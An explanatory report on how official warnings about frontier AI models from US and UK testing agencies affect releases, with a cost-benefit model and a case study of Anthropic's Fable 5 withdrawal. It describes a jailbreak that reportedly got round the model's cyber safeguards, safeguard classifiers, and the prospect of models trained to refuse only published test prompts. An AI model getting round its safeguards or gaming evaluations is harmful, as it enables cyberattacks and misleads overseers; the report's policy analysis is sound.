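# Who acts on official warnings about AI models, and when those warnings change a release

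## Official warnings about AI models and the agencies that issue them

An official warning about an AI model is a statement by a public body that a named model poses a stated risk, with no order attached. For example, the model might help attackers break into computer networks, or users might easily get round its refusals. The public body may publish the warning or give it privately to the developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Because the developer remains free to release the model, whether a warning changes anything depends on who hears it and what they can do to the developer. A customer can decline to buy the model, for instance, and a cloud company can decline to host it.

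In the United States, the job of testing frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time) belongs mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both agencies get access to some models before the public does, but they can't stop a release.

### What CAISI and AISI do

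Britain set up AISI in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. Its staff measure what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). For example, AISI tests models' cyber abilities with tasks that each target a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also puts models in "cyber ranges", simulated networks with vulnerabilities, to see whether they can plan and carry out a long attack on their own.

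CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. By November 2026 it had another new name, shown on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Under the mandate on that page, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for back doors and other security flaws. The center must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"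 by foreign governments, which sits oddly with its role in testing the same industry.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns led it for four days in April 2026, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter to Lutnick. NIST's director has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could soften or suppress the findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

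Developers provide access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when a spokesperson confirmed that the two older agreements continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) noted. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Safeguards, such as refusal training and automated filters, keep a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Reducing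 them lets testers see what the model can do if somebody defeats them.

An agreement of this kind only lets the government examine the model. NIST's description of the center lists no power to block, delay or attach conditions to a release. Congress has not written the center's responsibilities into law, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that extra funding alone might not fix that weakness. During the White House's discussions in May, some officials pushed for a system that would give the government first access to new models without letting it block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). AISI is in no stronger a position, because the leading developers give it access voluntarily.

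AISI's second problem is that most of the models it wants to see are American. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Politico report from September 24, 2026 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

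The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, attributed the reversal to the Telegraph alone and had no immediate reply from the companies or Trump's representatives. Still, the episode shows that the administration can shut AISI out without a law or an order.

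### The forms a warning can take

Official warnings come in four main forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A private notice to the developer. The testers tell the company what they found, and nobody outside the company and the government learns of it. Feedback of this sort is the ordinary product of CAISI's agreements.
2. A confidential briefing of selected firms. Here the agency also tells a few outsiders, typically those with something to protect, such as a bank or a utility that needs to repair its software before attackers get hold of the model. The firms can defend themselves, but if they have promised confidentiality they cannot warn anyone else.
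3. A published test report. Anyone can read it, including customers, journalists and rival developers. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, and NIST reported that it outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model most capable at cyberattack. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it.)
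4. An advisory to an industry. An agency tells the firms in a sector what the risk is and what they should do about it. A bank supervisor might, for example, write to banks about a model that is good at finding flaws in payment software. The letter would bind nobody, but a bank that ignored it would have some explaining to do after a breach.

The ranking is based on how many people can apply pressure and how clearly they know what to do. It does not predict results in a particular case, because the weakest form of warning goes directly to the only party that can fix the model.

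Warnings are often confused with two other government actions, designations and orders. A designation is a formal label that legally restricts who may buy from a company, such as the "supply chain risk" label that the administration has fought in court to attach to Anthropic. An order is a legally binding instruction that a developer must obey or challenge in court, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

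Requests are harder to classify. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a launch in advance. A request has no more legal force than a warning, but it names the action the government wants, and the developer has to guess what will follow if it declines.

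### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section deals with frontier models and has three provisions that matter for warnings.

In Section 3(a), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the agencies decide what to share.

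Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework. A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is a covered one, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, but the partners may well have the model before the public does. The government and the developer choose the partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. The second form of warning, the confidential briefing, would fit naturally at this stage, although the order does not require anyone to brief the partners on what the tests found.

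Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a bad test result under the framework does not by itself give anyone the power to hold a model back.

The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Secretary has a consulting role, through the director of NIST, but the NSA makes the decision. Because CAISI's mandate is for unclassified evaluations, this arrangement moves the most sensitive cyber findings about American models into a process that is secret from the start.

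Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a persistent opponent of the administration, pointed to the sequence of events. The export controls on Anthropic came ten days after the order. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. In July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that a White House official had told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Conner's chronology is solid, and the part about OpenAI rests on the company's own statement. It is a plausible inference that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. For judging warnings, it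 is more useful to note that White House offices made the request and the Commerce Department used its powers over exports. Neither step drew on any authority that CAISI has as a tester.

### How much is published

On June 9, 2026, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Members of Congress from both parties responded with letters. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter urging two White House officials to let the center's research appear, and in August Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". The administration does not seem to have confirmed the instruction in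 public. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, the White House did not answer the specific questions.

NIST lists several CAISI publications from after June, among them the Kimi K3 assessment, reports on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and draft guidance on how to evaluate AI systems. The Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad, but the list includes no report since June on an American model. The reports on Chinese models have also become narrower, according to Khanna, who cited press accounts that CAISI no longer publishes what it finds about censorship and propaganda in those models. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed the center to do that research and, "as appropriate", publish it.

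How much the pause changed is hard to measure, because CAISI had published few of its findings before it. The reports on named models that NIST lists from the year before the pause are about DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The most recent published test of a model before its release was a joint exercise with AISI, from when the American body was still called the AI Safety Institute. That is a small public record for more than 40 evaluations, and the pause seems to have ended what little disclosure there was. In May the Commerce Department had also removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

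The testing framework is secret as well. The administration finished it around the start of August and reviewed it with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. The order does not require publication, and CBS News found the framework still unreleased on September 10. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project then produced 132 pages of records, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In the autumn, the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses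 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) identified both gaps, among others, in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders also do not know what happens after a worrying result, such as whether the agencies must tell the developer or may tell the trusted partners.

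The official warnings that are now public are mostly about models whose release they are unlikely to change. CAISI publishes on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have little reason to heed an American agency and could not recall the files if they wanted to. NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai had released the model. Such a report can still help a company decide what to install, but it cannot undo the release. A large customer or an insurer might still influence an American developer, but the findings on American models stay with the company, the government and perhaps a few chosen partners. If CAISI has published nothing about an American model since June, a buyer cannot conclude that the model is safe, because one would expect no publication whether testers found it harmless or alarming.

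## What makes a developer delay or change a release

A developer that receives an official warning can still release the model. Its reasons for launching on time are mostly commercial, since each week of delay means lost sales and a fix can make the product slower or more restrictive. The developer has to weigh these against the losses that customers, cloud companies, insurers and others might cause if it ignores the warning.

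### Weighing a delay against the losses it averts

A simple model treats the release decision as a comparison between these two amounts. The developer changes course when

Σ (Δpᵢ × Lᵢ) > C

Here i stands for each audience in turn, meaning each group that learns of the warning and could act on it in a way the developer feels. The sign Σ means that one adds up the results for all of them. The other terms are:

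- Δpᵢ is the change in the probability that audience i acts: the probability if the developer releases as planned, minus the probability if it delays or fixes the model first.
- Lᵢ is the developer's loss if that audience acts.
- C is the cost of the delay or fix, including lost sales, engineering time and any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime.

All of these are the developer's own estimates. A threat that the company has not heard of, or does not believe, counts for nothing.

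Δp is the drop in probability that a fix would produce, which can be smaller than the rise the warning caused. Suppose a warning raises the chance that a bank cancels its contract from 5% to 60%, and a fix would bring it back down to 20%. Then Δp is 40 percentage points, not 55, because the bank would still be warier than before the warning. If the bank has already decided to leave regardless, Δp is zero and the fix gains the developer nothing. An audience therefore has the most influence while its decision still depends on what the developer does.

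Expected losses from different audiences can be added together even when the audiences influence one another, provided each probability accounts for that influence. For example, the probability that a bank cancels should include the chance that an insurer's refusal prompts it to. The losses also must not overlap. If a company's share price falls because investors expect it to lose a contract, adding that fall to the loss from the contract counts the same money twice.

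The model leaves out some motives and options. A company might pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin, and its managers may not want to cause harm, which one could add as another term on the left. Besides releasing or delaying an AI model, developers can restrict it to certain users or strengthen its safeguards. A rational company would pick the option that averts the most loss net of its cost, so a warning too weak to justify a month's delay may still justify a stricter filter.

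Three things move the numbers a lot: timing, reversibility and what rivals do.

The timing of a warning matters partly because models go out of date quickly. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, calculated how often eight leading developers improved their best scores on 20 benchmarks, or standard tests. The median developer did so every 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the type of capability. A four-week delay therefore takes up roughly a third of the time before the developer would normally have something better to sell. The company permanently loses the sales it would have made during the delay if the next model still arrives on schedule, but mostly receives the money later if the whole schedule slips. A warning that arrives early in testing may not delay the release at all, because engineers can fix the problem while other work goes on.

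Developers have less reason to delay a release they can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own or rented computers can restrict or withdraw it later, so it may prefer to launch, see whether anybody acts, and make the fix then. The later fix does nothing for people whom the model has already helped someone to harm. An open-weight release is permanent, so a few weeks of extra testing are more valuable, and pressure has to come before the launch. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect developers to release highly capable models openly if governments keep to light regulation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier development, and other people would give different forecasts. If they are right, more and more release decisions will be irreversible.

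Developers have more to lose from delaying a release when they have rivals, because some customers will switch permanently if a competitor launches a similar model during the delay. Barnett and Scher list corporate racing among the main drawbacks of light regulation for this sort of reason. Each developer would lose much less if the warning concerned a weakness shared by all the leading models and delayed all of them.

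Rivals also make customers' threats to leave credible, because customers have somewhere else to go. In 2007 a study linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart problems, and the US drug regulator put its strongest type of warning on the label. Dave and colleagues calculated from published data how prescriptions then changed in Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. Avandia's share of prescriptions for its class of drugs fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest, while doctors prescribed more pioglitazone, a close substitute. It's unclear how much of the fall was due to the study and how much to the official warning.

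### An illustrative calculation

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a new model brings in 20% of that revenue and that the company loses all of the model's revenue during a delay. A four-week delay would then cost about $1.05 billion.

Suppose one customer has a $200 million contract and would be 50 percentage points less likely to leave if the company delayed the model. The delay would avert an expected loss of $100 million, but it would cost about ten times that, so the company would launch on time. Avoiding a $100 million loss would justify a delay of less than three days.

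A full four-week delay would be justified only if it averted an expected loss of about 1.5% of annual revenue ($68 billion at that quarter's rate), or about $1 billion. If Δp is again 50 percentage points, the revenue at stake has to be about $2.1 billion. A single $200 million customer is far too small, but several large customers acting together might account for that much, as might one cloud company through which many of them buy. A full calculation would repeat this for every audience.

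The same $100 million is a stronger incentive if the developer can fix the model without delaying it. If a stricter filter annoyed enough users to reduce the new model's revenue by 2%, the developer would lose $68 million a quarter. It would accept that loss for three months to keep the customer, but not for a year.

The 20% is the least certain number here. Many customers would keep paying for the old model during a delay, so the figure should include only the revenue that the new model adds. At 5%, the four-week delay would cost about $260 million, and three customers like the one above would outweigh it.

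Both losses are smaller when measured in profit instead of revenue. If the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar after avoidable costs, the delay costs about $420 million and the expected loss on the contract is $40 million. The ratio is still about ten to one, and it changes only if the two margins differ. For example, a developer that has already paid for its computing capacity saves very little by launching late, so nearly all of the lost revenue is lost profit. A contract that needs a lot of staff support is worth less than its price suggests.

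Fines, legal fees and higher insurance premiums come straight out of profit, so they matter more, dollar for dollar, than lost sales. At a 40% margin, a $100 million fine reduces profit as much as losing $250 million of sales. The company's overall profit is the wrong number to use in these calculations, because a developer that reports a loss for the quarter can still lose money by delaying a release.

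### The action cycle

The calculation depends on audiences hearing a warning and responding to it. Research on disclosure laws suggests that many schemes fail at this step. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies, such as nutrition labels and school report cards, that make organizations publish facts about their products or practices, and finds that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive.

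An earlier paper, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, sets out what has to happen for disclosure to work. The "action cycle" has six steps:

1. The government sets up a disclosure rule.
2. Companies publish new information.
3. Users of the information, such as shoppers or investors, notice it and weigh it up.
4. The users act differently.
5. The companies notice the change and work out what it means.
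6. The companies respond.

The chain can break at any point after the first, and even a complete chain can produce the wrong result. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from policies that achieve their goals. If shoppers use nutrition labels to choose cookies with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behavior without reducing heart disease. Similarly, a warning might lead businesses to replace the named model with an untested rival that has worse safeguards.

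Their main finding is that information has to become part of how people already make decisions. It must be useful, easy to understand, and available when and where people are deciding. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet these conditions. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window. Early research found that restaurants with a C lost revenue, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to the hospital with food-related illnesses.

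State schemes for disclosing medical errors did much worse, although the risk was far greater. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. But patients still relied on their doctors, families and friends, and many had little choice of hospital anyway, so a high estimate of deaths is evidently not enough to change what people do.

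A business customer's security review, or the date its contract comes up for renewal, is probably the closest equivalent for AI models to a notice in a restaurant window. A finding that fits into the review is much more likely to affect the customer's decision than a long technical report that arrives two months after the customer has signed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that transparency about AI can help consumers, the public and policymakers make better-informed decisions. That is plausible, but the restaurant and hospital cases suggest that it depends heavily on how and when the information reaches them.

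The developer also has to understand why customers are leaving. Fung and colleagues give the example of a cereal maker that blames falling sales on a competitor's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. Customers who want safer AI models need to give their reasons for leaving. If a bank switches to another AI supplier without explaining why, the developer may think its price was too high.

Sometimes companies act before anybody has responded. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their emissions came out. This fits the inequality, which counts the losses a company expects. An agency can therefore lose influence if it stops publishing its findings. A developer that expects CAISI to publish a bad result has a reason to fix the model beforehand, and the reported pause in CAISI's public reports removes much of that reason for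 American developers.

Companies can also improve little beyond what the public sees. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, note that hospitals required to report some aspects of patient safety may discourage high-risk patients or let unreported risks grow. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a published test without stopping it from helping with slightly different ones.

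The comparison with disclosure laws is limited because those laws require regular, standardized information about every company in a market. Official warnings about AI come irregularly, cover one or two models and may be secret. A diner can compare one restaurant's A grade with the C next door, but a business that reads a warning about one model often has no equivalent result for the alternatives.

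### A simulation with a regulator that publishes advisories

Dave and colleagues built a simulated AI market that contains many of these links. They mainly studied whether test makers should keep their questions secret, but the market also includes a regulator that can publish advisories about developers.

The simulation has six fictional developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of investor, a news outlet, a regulator and an evaluator that publishes test scores. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month, and in every round the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. In one version, language models make the decisions for the developers, the investors and the regulator. In another, everybody follows fixed rules. Customers and the news outlet follow rules in both. The regulator can publish advisories, request voluntary commitments, require disclosure,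 commission audits, impose sanctions or open emergency investigations. Like CAISI and AISI, it cannot use an audit to block a release.

An advisory makes businesses and cautious individuals trust public leaderboards 10% less, but this is an assumption the researchers wrote into the code, not a finding. The effect is also small. The most cautious type of business customer bases 25% of its estimate of a model's quality on the leaderboard score and 75% on its own experience. One advisory lowers the score's share to 22.5%. If the score suggests a quality of 0.8 and the customer's experience suggests 0.6, the estimate drops from 0.650 to 0.645. The advisory also reduces trust in leaderboard scores generally, whereas a real warning would presumably reduce demand for the model it named.

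The developers' responses are also mostly assumed. Developers that follow fixed rules move two percentage points of their budget from research to safety for each recent intervention against them, up to a limit of six. A critical safety incident moves twelve points. The language models playing developers receive no information about the regulator's actions and can respond only to the consequences.

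When the researchers removed the regulator, the effect on how far one company dominated the market was small or changed direction between runs, and they drew no conclusion. The test could not have isolated the effect of the advisories, because removing the regulator also removed the audits and sanctions. Removing safety incidents increased the leading developer's market share more consistently, to between 78% and 82% in four runs, compared with 59% to 74% in the matching runs with incidents.

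None of this is good evidence about release decisions, because the simulated developers improve their models continuously and cannot delay, restrict or withdraw one. The simulation also omits companies' private pre-launch tests, business customers' own testing and government purchasing rules, which could all matter more than leaderboards. Dave and colleagues say they offer hypotheses and do not predict any real market. In their most reassuring check, the two versions agreed on the direction of change for 12 of 13 benchmarks, but that check concerned secret test questions and did not cover advisories. A more useful experiment would give each developer a launch date, include an advisory that names a particular model, and compare otherwise identical runs with and without the advisory.

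### Telling a changed release from shifted blame

A developer under pressure can also change who will be blamed for any harm, which is often cheaper than changing the model. Suppose a fix costs $60 million and reduces the company's expected loss by $100 million, while a reassuring statement costs $1 million and reduces it by $50 million. The company would gain $40 million from the fix or $49 million from the statement. Once it has made the statement, the fix can avert at most the remaining $50 million of expected loss, which is less than the $60 million the fix costs.

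The political scientist Christopher Hood has studied how governments do this. Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, describe three strategies, and each has an obvious equivalent for an AI company:

- Agency strategies limit formal responsibility, for example by delegating a task. A developer might write a contract that makes the customer responsible for any misuse.
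- Policy strategies use fixed procedures, so that nobody can criticize a personal decision. A developer might point out that it followed its published safety framework to the letter.
- Presentational strategies try to change what people think, through excuses, arguments or spin. A developer might call the agency's test unrealistic.

The first two can deflect blame only if they are in place before a scandal. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) similarly separate anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance. A developer's terms of use from before the launch are therefore worth reading along with its statements after a warning.

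Hood and colleagues expected officials in a crisis to retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. The researchers tested this on about 100 days of newspaper coverage of two school exam failures, in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. The pattern fitted loosely. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, but they did not start with a simple denial, and new rounds of blame followed some of the resignations. The study also gives reason to doubt how well spin works. If the reassuring statement in the example averted only $10 million, the company would be better off with the fix.

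In the English case, the chair of the exam regulator lost his job and the education secretary later resigned, which dealt with blame. Separately, officials helped the students by regrading exams, and 1,945 candidates received higher overall grades. An observer should look for both kinds of response with an AI model, and the table below lists the equivalent questions.

| What to check | Sign of a changed release | Sign of shifted blame |
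|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model, and when? | The date moves or access narrows, compared with a plan from before the warning | The date and access stay the same, but the terms of use change |
| Does it still help with dangerous requests? | Outside testers try the original requests and new variations, and the model helps less often | The model refuses only the published examples, or nobody repeats the test |
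| What did the developer give up? | Sales, features or time | Very little beyond a statement, a disclaimer or a new committee |
| Does the change last? | It stays until a new test shows that the problem has gone | It ends when the news coverage does |

A developer that starts checking the identity of users who want help with cybersecurity narrows access and also gives itself someone else to blame. The checks should count as a changed release if they keep people out. Commissioning an outside inquiry doesn't change the release by itself, but it may lead to a fix later, so an observer has to wait for the result.

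Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blame can be useful because it can help establish who is responsible. If a customer's contract makes the developer pay for harm the model causes, the developer has more to lose from ignoring a warning. Shifting responsibility becomes a problem when it moves away from the only company that can fix the model.

These checks do not prove that a warning caused a change. Bugs and shortages of computing power also delay launches, and a company may have planned a limited release all along. A review of Hood's book published by the London School of Economics notes that Hood sees "credit-claiming" as a motive alongside avoiding blame. A developer could get good publicity from holding back a model because it is supposedly too powerful. Internal plans from before the warning are the best evidence of whether it changed the release, followed by public statements about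 the launch date.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 does well on the first check because the company restricted access and said the government had asked it to. The second check is much harder to apply because it requires testing the same model before and after the change. When the original findings are secret, only the agency and the developer know which requests to repeat.

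## Warning the developer privately

Customers, insurers and investors cannot react to a private warning, so nearly all the terms on the left of the inequality are zero. The developer still wants to avoid harm itself, and it has to guess what the government will do if the developer ignores the warning.

In June 2026, two developers responded differently to government requests. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, but the company did so only after the Commerce Department issued an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order.

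### How Anthropic came to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

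Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The Commerce Department had reviewed Fable 5 and found no significant concerns, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ordinary private testing had therefore produced no warning.

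The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, sells its models through a cloud service and makes its own models. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and on Friday morning.

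Accounts differ on when the administration first contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. People on Anthropic's side say the first call came at about 1 p.m. (1:15, according to the Times) and that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The officials cited a national security threat but did not explain it. Anthropic's executives asked for more information, and the deadline passed.

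Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a license to offer either model abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei called Lutnick back after realizing the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the call that both sides agree took place.

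### The disagreement over the request and the evidence

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to the administration, gave the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the issue at the outset and said it would do nothing (*They screwed us*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a Politico account in which officials described the export controls as a last resort and Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that this was a bad decision.

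Anthropic gave its own account on the night of the shutdown, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that Lutnick's letter contained no details. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said that the software flaws in it were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

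These accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, arguing that the finding did not justify it. The dispute is about whether the company also refused to make a fix. If it really had only 90 minutes and no details, it had no realistic chance of making one and could only withdraw the model or refuse. If officials had been explaining the problem since the early morning, Anthropic looks much less reasonable.

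Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report's findings justified. She thought the researchers had got Fable 5 to do the kind of ordinary defensive work it was built for, and she said on social media that this was not a jailbreak.

Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she was not a randomly selected reviewer, but other people reached similar conclusions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). They argued that other leading models had the same issue (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Several US officials also told the Times that a document from Amazon was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying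 capabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw. All eight could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the underlying model. That is far more serious than what Moussouris described, although she may not have seen what the other five companies found. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion drove the decision, disputing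 Amazon's report would not have changed it.

### What Anthropic changed

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. While Lutnick's order was in force, CAISI's technical opinion helped decide when Fable 5 could return, an influence it does not normally have.

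Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not show how well it handles variations of the technique. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards too, it is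 hard to see why the government needed to remove the model from the market.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
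3. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
4. It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The commitments and a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks could affect later releases, but they did not make Fable 5 any safer on July 1.

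By the checks in the previous section, this counts as a changed release. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales, government testers examined the new safeguards, and programmers got a more irritating product. It is less clear how much risk the change removed. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The user may get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its safeguards stop the request, or could go to a competitor.

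### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before it launched the limited preview on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the first group to around 20 companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that even after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plan, Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned against going ahead until more agencies had signed off.

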